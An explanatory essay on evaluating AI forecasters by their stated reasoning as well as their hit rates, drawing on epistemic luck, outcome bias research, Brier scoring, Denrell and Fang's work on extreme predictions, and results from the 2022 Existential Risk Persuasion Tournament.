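# Right for the wrong reasons: judging AI forecasters by their stated reasoning as well as their results

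## How a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons

AI forecasters are people who publish predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, how much companies will spend on building them, and when particular milestones will arrive. Some are researchers in the field, some are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and some write essays or scenarios for a wide public. Once the date in a prediction has passed, readers usually judge the forecaster by whether it came true. Many forecasters also publish a rationale, a written explanation of their reasoning, which readers can check too.

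A forecaster may be right even though their explanation was mistaken. Philosophers call this kind of success epistemic luck. In forecasting, it means being right, or scoring well, in a way that the forecaster's reasons do not explain and that the same reasoning would not reliably repeat. The problem is worse when progress is fast, because anyone who leaned towards "fast" then makes correct predictions, whatever their reasons.

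A current dispute depends on this point. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) looks back on a 2015 conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Matthews, then a journalist, wrote at the time that worries about AI were leading the movement astray. He now says he was obviously wrong. He had taken the silence of mainstream institutions as evidence that there was little to worry about, and he had distrusted any argument that needed long imaginative leaps. His largest change of mind is that he trusts the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more", though he calls this a blunt heuristic.

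Most of Matthews's evidence is a record of results. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from that milieu, made predictions for 2025 that Matthews rates as very accurate. Their main error was to underestimate AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the actual figure on track for $650–700 billion. In both cases, even people who expected rapid growth guessed too low. Good reasoning could produce such a record, but so could a general inclination to predict growth in years when growth kept happening.

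Another former sceptic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, drew a different lesson. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that he changed his view sharply once he saw the empirical case that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. He was responding to evidence about the technology, which doesn't settle how far to trust any group of forecasters on the next question. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter doubted that the AI safety community's work had changed much. A second, who had once dismissed AI, granted that the community had been right about progress and sided with Matthews for that reason alone, calling its effect on the risks a different debate. The two questions are indeed separate, because the community could have forecast well without its work being useful.

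The number of correct predictions can also overstate a forecaster's skill. Benchmark scores, company revenue and spending on data centres all tend to rise when AI progress is quick. Twenty correct predictions that each depended on quick progress are therefore much weaker evidence of skill than twenty about unrelated matters.

### Lucky evidence and lucky truth

Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning a true belief held on good grounds. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His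 belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted in Jones's.

A case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* comes closer to forecasting. A man in his office believes that his front door is locked because he remembers locking it and checking it three times. Since then, his wife has come home and unlocked the door, but she locked it when she left, which she seldom does. His belief is still true, but no longer because he locked the door.

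Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI systems, will pass 80% by December, because developers will train their models with ten times more computation. No developer does, but somebody finds a better training method, and the score passes 80% in November. The prediction was correct, but the mechanism stated in the rationale, more computation, played no part in the result.

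When a belief is true by luck, this is called veritic luck. *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (Pritchard, 2015) defines it using possible worlds, or other ways things could have gone. An event is lucky if it happens but would not happen in a wide class of close possible worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. A true belief is lucky if the basis on which the person formed it could easily have led to a false belief. In Pritchard's example, a farmer mistakes a hairy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. If the sheep had wandered off, the farmer would have formed the same belief on the same basis and been wrong. The more easily the belief could have been false, the luckier it is.

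Evidential luck is luck in having the evidence, and Pritchard counts it as harmless. In the encyclopedia's example, a bank teller looks up just as a robber's mask slips and recognises him as the bank's president. She was lucky to see his face, but once she had seen it she could not easily have been mistaken. A forecaster who hears about an unreleased model in a chance conversation, and correctly forecasts its performance, is lucky in the same way. The forecast deserves full credit, but it is a poor guide to the forecaster's next one, which may come without such a conversation.

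Pritchard's possible-worlds test can miss a belief that is right for bad reasons if the belief would be true in nearly any case. The encyclopedia reports an objection by the philosophers Avram Hiller and Ram Neta, in which Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so the inferred statement is true in every nearby world, and the test does not count Smith's belief as lucky even though he has no evidence about Brown. Fast AI progress may also have been bound to happen under nearly any likely course of events. If so, a person who predicted it for a bad reason would have been right in nearly all of them, and the test would not count that success as lucky. The definition for forecasters therefore requires both that the reasons explain the success and that the same reasoning hold up on other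 questions, including those where fast progress is far from assured.

Graders have to decide how wrong a reason must be before the forecaster loses credit. The philosopher Peter Klein describes a man who believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein holds that the man still knows about the appointment because his false belief is close enough to the truth, though the case is controversial, according to the encyclopedia's entry. Rationales contain many errors of this size, such as a growth rate that was somewhat off, and it would be harsh to call a forecaster lucky because of them. Crediting computation for a gain that came from a new training method is a different sort of error, and graders have to use judgment for errors that fall between the two.

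### When the belief is a probability

The philosophers' cases concern beliefs that are either true or false. Forecasters mostly give probabilities, and a single event cannot make a probability true or false. If someone gives a 70% chance that a benchmark score will pass 80% by December, and it does not, 70% may still have been the best estimate given the evidence.

A single event carries a little information. Suppose one forecaster gave the event a probability of 90% and another gave it 60%, and a reader thought the two figures equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the reader should favour the 90% figure by odds of three to two (0.9 divided by 0.6). That is a small shift, so it takes many reasonably independent questions to tell which forecaster is better.

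When forecasts are probabilities, then, luck can affect the score over a set of questions in two ways. First, events that could have gone either way may happen to go the way the forecaster favored, though this tends to average out over more questions. Second, the probabilities may have been about right for reasons that had little to do with what was going on, as in the benchmark example above. Adding questions does not help with this second kind of luck if they all share the same underlying cause.

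A forecast can have good or bad reasoning and a good or bad outcome, so there are four combinations. In the table, two forecasters each gave an 80% chance that the benchmark score would pass its mark by December.

| | The score passes the mark | The score falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning:** the forecaster projects a measured trend in training computation | Computation grows as projected and lifts the score | A fire at a chip factory delays the large training runs |
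| **Bad reasoning:** the forecaster was impressed by a confident chief executive | A new training method lifts the score | Nothing supported the forecast except the executive's confidence |

A reader who looks only at results gives the same credit to everyone whose forecast was right and the same blame to everyone whose forecast was wrong. When AI progresses quickly for several years, people who expected speed for poor reasons get as much credit as people who expected it for good ones, and careful forecasters who had sound reasons to expect delay look foolish.

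### Outcome bias

People make this mistake even when they know better. Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, describe how people judge decisions by their results, even when a wise decision turns out badly or an unwise one turns out well. In the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested how well people respect the difference between a good decision and a good outcome, which decision analysts regard as elementary.

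In one study, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His physician decided to operate, and the man recovered in one version and died in another. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the decision and the odds were identical. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest.

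Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a decision's outcome should affect its rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still favoured the successful decisions. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated successes higher.

In a later experiment, 40 people rated a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble, so a loss could not suggest that he had overlooked something, whereas a patient's death in the medical cases might have suggested to the students that the physician had missed a warning sign. When he gambled, people rated his decision at 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and at −6.5 if he lost. The result of the gamble affected the ratings even when he declined it. Taking the certain $200 was rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and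 at 9.3 if it would have paid out.

The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect when it repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could recall an earlier rating and repeat it. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64. Participants in both studies judged decisions rather than forecasters, but outcomes probably influence readers of forecasts too.

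Results are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are a fair guide when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. Their experiments removed this reason for relying on outcomes by telling people everything the decision maker knew. A reader who sees only "85%" doesn't know what the forecast was based on, so the result is almost the only evidence available. A published rationale lets the reader examine the grounds directly and rely less on the result, but it may be incomplete because forecasters may leave out what really moved them, or may not know.

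### What the Brier score measures

Forecasting tournaments judge forecasters with a formula, most commonly the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

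The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The score to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For a forecaster whose belief is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 100% worsens it to 0.30. If the formula used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the same exaggeration would improve the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30, so forecasters would have a reason to overstate their confidence.

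A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but its scores don't depend on the reasons behind them. It can distinguish between two forecasters only on questions where they gave different probabilities. Imagine ten questions about AI progress, of which eight resolve "fast" and two "slow". Forecaster A gave "fast" a 90% chance on all ten, while Forecaster B gave it 90% on the eight and 40% on the two. For comparison, the table adds a forecaster who always says 80% and a sceptic who always says 30%. The last column shows the average scores if all ten questions had resolved "fast".

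| Forecaster | Each "fast" question | Each "slow" question | Average over all ten | Average had all ten been "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on all | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| B: 90% on eight, 40% on two | 0.01 | 0.16 (0.36 if "fast") | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80% on all | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Sceptic: 30% on all | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

A and B score the same on the eight questions that resolved "fast", so all of B's advantage comes from the two that resolved "slow". A still looks impressive beside the sceptic, with a score of 0.17 against 0.41, and people tend to make that comparison when they say that believers in fast progress were vindicated. But A does slightly worse than someone who knew only that about four questions in five would resolve "fast". If progress had been a little quicker and all ten questions had resolved "fast", A would have beaten B, and B's ability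 to tell the questions apart would have counted against B. Under some conditions, a correct extreme prediction can even be a sign of poor judgment.

Timing makes this worse. Many questions have the form "Will this happen by 2030?" Such a question can resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but can resolve no only once the deadline has passed. A tally taken halfway therefore includes too many fast outcomes and too few of the slow ones that would distinguish A from B. This is one reason to look closely at sets of questions whose short deadlines have all passed, such as the short-deadline questions from the 2022 existential risk tournament.

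B's record shouldn't impress anyone much either. There are 45 ways to choose two questions out of ten, so if 45 forecasters each marked down two at random, one on average would pick the right pair. B might also have marked those two down for the wrong reason, such as expecting new regulation to slow developers when a chip shortage did, and its score would be the same.

### Three ways to check the reasons

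One remedy is to test the stated mechanism against intermediate evidence, which is evidence from before or alongside the final outcome about whether the mechanism is at work. If the rationale was that more training computation will raise benchmark scores, a reader can look up whether computation grew as the forecaster expected and whether the models that received more of it improved more. In the example where a new training method raised the score, this check would show that the forecaster was lucky. The check requires a rationale specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "progress will continue."

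Forecasts can also be scored against other people's judgments, which is useful when the event is decades away or would leave nobody alive to score the forecast. If skilled forecasters who have studied the same question mostly give probabilities near 10%, someone who gives 90% should explain the difference. But a method that rewards agreement will also reward any error the group shares. In 2015, Matthews was reassured that few mainstream experts shared the worry about AI, and the mainstream was mistaken.

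The remaining check is whether the reasons behind the hits also predicted the misses. Forecaster A's reason, that AI progress is fast, implied about 90% on every question and did not distinguish the two that turned out differently. A reader judging B would want to know what the rationale said about those two, and whether the same argument, applied honestly, would also have lowered the probability on any of the other eight. Matthews gives a harder case. He says reasoning from first principles and long extrapolation have worked "shockingly well" for AI, but he also cites the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, as an example of that kind of speculation going badly wrong. Anyone who wants to trust the method on the next question needs to explain why it succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

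## When a correct extreme prediction signals poor judgment

People often become famous for predicting something big that almost nobody else expected, but Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a reason to trust them less. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to every new signal will predict them often and usually be wrong. So when an extreme outcome happens, the few people who predicted it are likely to include many of these poor forecasters.

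Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, both business-school professors, derived this result from a formal model of forecasting. They then compared it with two laboratory experiments and with the records of professional economists.

### A worked example

Suppose two people forecast the same quantity every year, such as how far an industry's growth will be above or below its usual rate. The outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so only about 2% exceed 2. Before each forecast, both people see a signal equal to the outcome plus random noise that also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

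Outcomes of 3 are very rare, so a signal of 3 is more likely to come from a smaller outcome with some upward noise than from an outcome of 3 with no noise. Because the outcome and the noise vary equally, a rational forecaster attributes half of any signal to each, and here reports 1.5. An overreactor ignores the noise and reports 3.

Now suppose the outcome is 2.5, a level reached or exceeded less than once in a hundred years. The rational forecaster will have forecast more than 2 only if the signal was above 4, which requires upward noise of more than 1.5 and has a probability of about 7%. The overreactor needed only a signal above 2, which has a probability of about 69%. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly forecast more than 2 is about ten times as likely to be an overreactor as a rational forecaster.

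Over all years, the overreactor's error is the noise, so the mean squared error is 1. The rational forecaster's error is half the difference between the noise and the outcome, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

| | Rational forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having forecast above 2 when the outcome is 2.5 | 7% | 69% |
| Mean squared error when the outcome is 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
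| How often the forecast is above 2, over all years | 0.2% | 8% |
| Share of those forecasts where the outcome is above 2 | 61% | 18% |
| Mean squared error over all years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreactor is more accurate in the extreme year, so anyone who looked only at that year would pick the worse forecaster. The overreactor is more accurate on average only when the outcome is more than about 1.7 from zero, which happens in about 8% of years.

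The overreactor's success was epistemic luck in the sense used here, because overreacting to signals worked that year but does badly in most others. It wasn't pure chance, since the signal did point to a high outcome.

### When the bold forecaster knows more

Both forecasters in the example have equally good signals. In practice, some forecasters have better information than others, which also makes a correct extreme forecast more likely. For example, an expert whose signal has a noise variance of only 0.25 can reasonably report 80% of the signal, with a mean squared error of 0.2. When the outcome is 2.5, this expert will forecast more than 2 half the time.

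Whether a correct extreme prediction is a good sign depends on who else was forecasting. If half the forecasters are experts and half are ordinary rational forecasters, someone who made the correct extreme prediction has an 88% chance of being an expert. If as many overreactors as experts join them, that chance falls to 40%, and the person is more likely than not an overreactor. The people who made the prediction would then have an average squared error of 0.66, somewhat worse than the whole group's 0.57.

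This explains why Denrell and Fang's result is compatible with the seemingly opposite principle that a correct prediction of a rare event should impress people more than a correct prediction of a common one. McKenzie and Amin (2002) asked some of the 105 students in an experiment to imagine two classmates who claim to predict the future better than most people and then predict who will walk into the room next. The results suggested that people take the rarity of an event into account when they judge such claims, and McKenzie and Amin showed that Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, could justify this. The principle works when forecasters differ mainly in how much they know, but fails when they differ mainly in how readily they make bold predictions. Denrell and Fang therefore needed to say only that a correct extreme prediction "may" indicate poor ability.

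### The experiments and the economists

The results of the two laboratory experiments matched the model. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013) reported that people who made wild bets that paid off were remembered for them but were on average the worst predictors. He linked the wild predictions to personality, and in Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he cited a tolerance for risk and being a non-conformist.

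Denrell and Fang took their evidence on professionals from the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts, in which about 50 economists predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. *That guy who called the big one?*, a Boston Globe article by Keohane (2011), describes their method. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They then compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

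The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the lowest overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. In remarks reprinted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions*, Fang has said that the pattern held for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If the pattern carried over to AI, it would count against people who became known for predicting either a sudden halt or an explosion.

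The economist Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of a financial company, explained why he raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 while others expected both to weaken. He had visited a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that there must be money out there. He was right, and came first in the Journal's ranking for the year, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two. One factory's sales are a very noisy signal about a national economy, and Sohn seems to have moved his forecasts a long way because of them, as the overreactor does.

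The field study has weaknesses, however. According to an undated post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations, the correlation between economists' rate of extreme hits and their average error was 0.53. This is substantial, but it accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error (0.53 squared), so many economists must have departed from the pattern. Three years is also a short period, according to the post, and the measure would produce some correlation by chance.

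The second objection is partly right. Even if all the economists were equally able in the long run, those who happened to make more unusual forecasts during those three years would probably have had both more extreme hits and larger errors. A stronger test would count hits in one period and measure errors in another. Sohn's earlier rankings provide that sort of comparison, but for only one person.

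The 20% threshold was also low. If the average forecast for inflation is 2%, a forecast of 2.4% counts as extreme. The study is therefore better evidence about economists who regularly stray from the consensus than about people who predict an upheaval.

### Scoring every forecast

Readers can keep one famous hit from misleading them by scoring all of the person's forecasts, including those for ordinary years. In the worked example, this reverses the ranking because the overreactor's gains in extreme years are smaller than the losses in all other years.

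Lerch and colleagues showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that scoring forecasts only after extreme events will discredit even the best available forecaster when signals are weak compared with the noise. If graders look only at cases where a catastrophe happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues concluded that considering all available cases is arguably the only remedy.

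Selective scoring also gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a financial crisis each year. If graders calculate a Brier score only when a crisis occurs, an honest 10% scores 0.81 and a claim of 100% scores a perfect 0. If they score every year, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09 and the exaggerated one 0.90. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only if graders apply it whether or not the event happens.

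A good forecaster can still warn of extreme possibilities. In the worked example, a rational forecaster who sees a signal of 3 makes a central forecast of 1.5, but should also give a 24% chance that the outcome will exceed 2. *Forecaster's Dilemma* suggests that graders who care most about extremes use this kind of forecast, a probability that the outcome will exceed a high threshold. If forecasters state this probability and graders score it every year, a forecaster who saw a real danger gets credit without predicting disaster outright.

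Finding all of a person's forecasts is often difficult. Keohane's main example is Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession and became famous when they came. Keohane lists three of Roubini's later predictions that failed. Roubini predicted that the authorities would have to close the markets in October 2008, but they stayed open. He also predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but oil ended the year just under $80 and the index closed above 1,115. All three predictions were too gloomy, which fits the idea that Roubini tended to expect the worst. But Keohane chose three memorable misses, which, like one memorable hit, are not a complete record of Roubini's forecasts.

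The same difficulty arises with essayists and company executives who talk about AI, many of whom never write down most of their expectations. A scenario such as *AI 2027* is easier to score in full because it has many dated predictions in one document.

Even a complete record can overstate the ability of someone who was lucky early. Denrell says that luck often leads to more luck, since a firm that has a great year by chance starts the next with an advantage. In *Underdogs and one-hit wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) found that when earlier results change the chances of later ones, success after an initial failure can sometimes indicate more ability than two successes in a row. Their work concerns individuals and firms in general, but early luck could help forecasters in a similar way. Someone whose first big prediction about AI came true may gain access to researchers and unpublished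 results, which would improve later forecasts even if the person's judgment stayed the same.

### When the extreme becomes normal

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns against blindly following a forecaster who happened to foresee a wildly successful disruptive technology. Many people who predicted rapid AI progress a decade ago could fit that description.

However, the model assumes that extreme outcomes are rare draws from a known distribution that stays the same from year to year. This is reasonable for inflation in a stable economy, but a technology that improves quickly and steadily may reach levels every year that would have been extreme the year before. A forecast that follows the trend will then look wild to people who expect a return to normal.

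Suppose the industry in the worked example is now growing faster, so outcomes centre on 2 instead of 0, with the same variance and the same noisy signals. One forecaster hasn't noticed and still reports half the signal. A second has measured the trend and reports half the signal plus 1, which is now the best estimate. The overreactor still reports the whole signal.

| | Chance of having forecast above 2 when the outcome is 2.5 | Mean squared error while outcomes centre on 2 | Mean squared error if they centre on 0 |
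|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old average | 7% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Overreactor | 69% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follows the trend | 69% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The trend follower and the overreactor are equally likely to have made the correct bold call, so a reader can't tell from the call alone which of them made it. While the trend lasts, the forecaster who keeps to the old average has the worst record of the three, despite being the best in a stable world. If the trend ends and the trend follower doesn't notice, the trend follower becomes the worst.

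Denrell distinguishes between making an unusual prediction and being well known for a correct one. Nate Silver became famous when he correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Denrell thinks Silver wasn't bold, because he was saying what many others were saying, only more precisely. Denrell also defends the people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed, because the data available then probably supported their doubts. For AI, the dispute is over what the data supported. If measured trends already implied rapid progress, the people who predicted it were more like Silver, and Denrell's defence of those who doubted the Beatles doesn't apply to the AI sceptics.

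The direction of a forecaster's errors provides some evidence of whether they overreact, because an overreactor's boldest forecasts tend to overshoot. In the original example, the outcome exceeded 2 in only 18% of the cases where the overreactor forecast that it would. The AI forecasts that Matthews praises mostly erred the other way. Aschenbrenner's figure for infrastructure and Cotra and Wildeford's for revenue were too low, whereas forecasters who overreacted to excitement about AI would more often have guessed too high. But these are only a few forecasts, and Matthews picked them after they had done well.

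When the numbers are ambiguous, a rationale can help a reader tell whether the forecaster projected a measured trend or was impressed by one demonstration of a new model. Such a demonstration is the same kind of evidence as Sohn's visit to the jeans maker. The reader still needs other forecasts to see how well that reasoning performs, and there may be very few on the largest questions about AI. A prediction that AI will transform the economy by 2040, for example, concerns a one-time event, so the forecaster's record has to come from smaller questions with earlier deadlines.

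## The 2022 existential risk tournament, scored in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, included many smaller questions of this kind alongside some very large ones. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from about two years to most of a century. About half were superforecasters, generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The rest were experts in one of these fields or in existential risk in general.

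By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers summarised the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected, and climate technology more slowly. A forecaster who generally expected fast progress would therefore have done better on AI but worse on climate technology.

### How the tournament worked

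Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated and revised their forecasts again. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. On questions about the distant future, they also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

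The organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept, but the two groups did not converge, Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the organisers on several analyses of the AI forecasts, gives figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* for a question about when an advanced AI system would exist. Over the tournament, the spread (standard deviation) of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while that of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused that growth. The superforecasters' agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because they reached it partly by talking to each other.

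### Four surprises in AI

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Two AI researchers also had a bet on the contest, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

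| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four, but they were surprised too. Their 8.6%, scored as a forecast of whether AI would win Olympiad gold by July 2025, has a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

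The scores on MATH show roughly how large the error was. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. A similar question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8%.

### The same lean in climate technology

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air. On these questions, the experts are climate experts, and the forecasts are each group's median for 2024.

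| | Climate experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about hydrogen and air capture, and the experts were further off. The experts' forecast for the cost of hydrogen was off by $4.00, and the superforecasters' was off by $3.00. For air capture, the experts forecast 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters forecast 32 times.

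In all six comparisons, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate on the four questions where progress was fast and less accurate on the two where it was slow. The imaginary Forecaster A, who gave "fast" a 90% chance on every question, would have had a similar record. However, the Forecasting Research Institute picked out these six results as surprises, so the pattern may be less consistent across all 38 questions.

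Perhaps the AI experts understood AI and had good grounds to expect rapid gains because they followed the research. The climate experts' mistake about a different technology may be unrelated. If so, the AI experts' success wasn't luck, and readers should give them more weight on the next AI question.

Or perhaps experts in general expect their own field to move fast. People often enter a field because they believe in its promise, and then work with colleagues who are trying to fulfil it. AI experts and climate experts would then both be optimistic for the same reason, and the AI experts would just have been lucky to work in the field that took off. In that case, readers should discount the experts' optimism about AI as much as optimism about hydrogen.

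The results published so far fit either reading. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so comparing them can't show that one person's inclination caused both an accurate forecast and an inaccurate one. Any inclination they shared would be common to a type of participant.

The same doubt applies to the superforecasters. They expected less change than the experts on all six questions, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. Their smaller errors on climate technology may have come only from a habit of expecting little change, so they don't show that the superforecasters understood electrolysers better than the climate experts did.

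### The data that would decide it

Researchers could use individual forecasts to tell these explanations apart, because participants also answered questions outside their own field. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how the organisers' analysis distinguished experts in a question's subject from experts in other subjects.

The AI experts' forecasts for hydrogen and air capture would offer one test. If they were as optimistic as the climate experts, they were probably optimistic about technology in general, and their success on AI would look lucky. If they were as cautious as the superforecasters, general optimism would not explain that success. The climate experts' forecasts for MATH and MMLU could be used to test them in the same way.

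Even if experts were cautious outside their own field, their optimism about AI could come from either knowledge or enthusiasm. To tell which, a grader would need AI questions on which progress turned out to be slow. An expert with real insight should have given lower probabilities of fast progress on those questions than on other AI questions, as Forecaster B did, while an enthusiast would have given high probabilities on all of them.

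The grader would also have very few experts to assess. Five AI experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and nine forecast the date of advanced AI. If the benchmark questions had similar numbers, two or three well-informed people could account for the experts' whole advantage, which would then be weak evidence about AI experts in general.

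### How much the AI result is worth

Suppose a reader has no initial view about whether the experts' probabilities for AI or the superforecasters' were the better ones. The last column of the AI table shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Odds of 65 to 1 would take the reader from 50% to over 98% confidence that the experts' probabilities were better.

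The results were not independent, though, because all four depended on language models becoming more capable. Steinhardt reports that by June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best results on both MATH and MMLU. Given that GPT-4 had far exceeded expectations on one benchmark, its success on another was much less surprising.

In the extreme case, whatever made the Olympiad result possible was also bound to produce the other three results. A group's probability for all four results together is then the same as its probability for the Olympiad result. The evidence is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, and the other three questions add no further evidence. Using one of the benchmarks as the deciding question instead gives a ratio between 2.2 and 3.5. These ratios take the reader from 50% to between 68% and 79%.

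The truth is probably between these extremes. If the three benchmarks shared one cause and the Olympiad depended on a separate one, the evidence would be between about 8 to 1 and 13 to 1. That is respectable, but much weaker than one would expect from four wins out of four.

Even 65 to 1 would favour only the experts' numbers, not their reasons.

### Why some participants expected slow progress

The teams' rationales give some direct evidence of participants' reasons, and Hadshar's analyses quote many of them. The quoted passages are mostly about spending, efficiency and the arrival of advanced AI, so they show how participants thought about AI progress in general rather than why they chose a particular number for MATH. The rationales also summarise each team's views as a whole, without separating superforecasters' arguments from experts'. Since superforecasters usually gave the lower forecasts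 on AI, the arguments for slow progress probably persuaded more of them.

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI training run by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. The expert figure includes participants from every field because few AI experts answered. The research organisation Epoch estimated that the largest run in 2023 cost about $60 million. If that estimate is right, spending had passed the superforecasters' median more than a year before the deadline, and the experts' median allowed for no growth after 2023.

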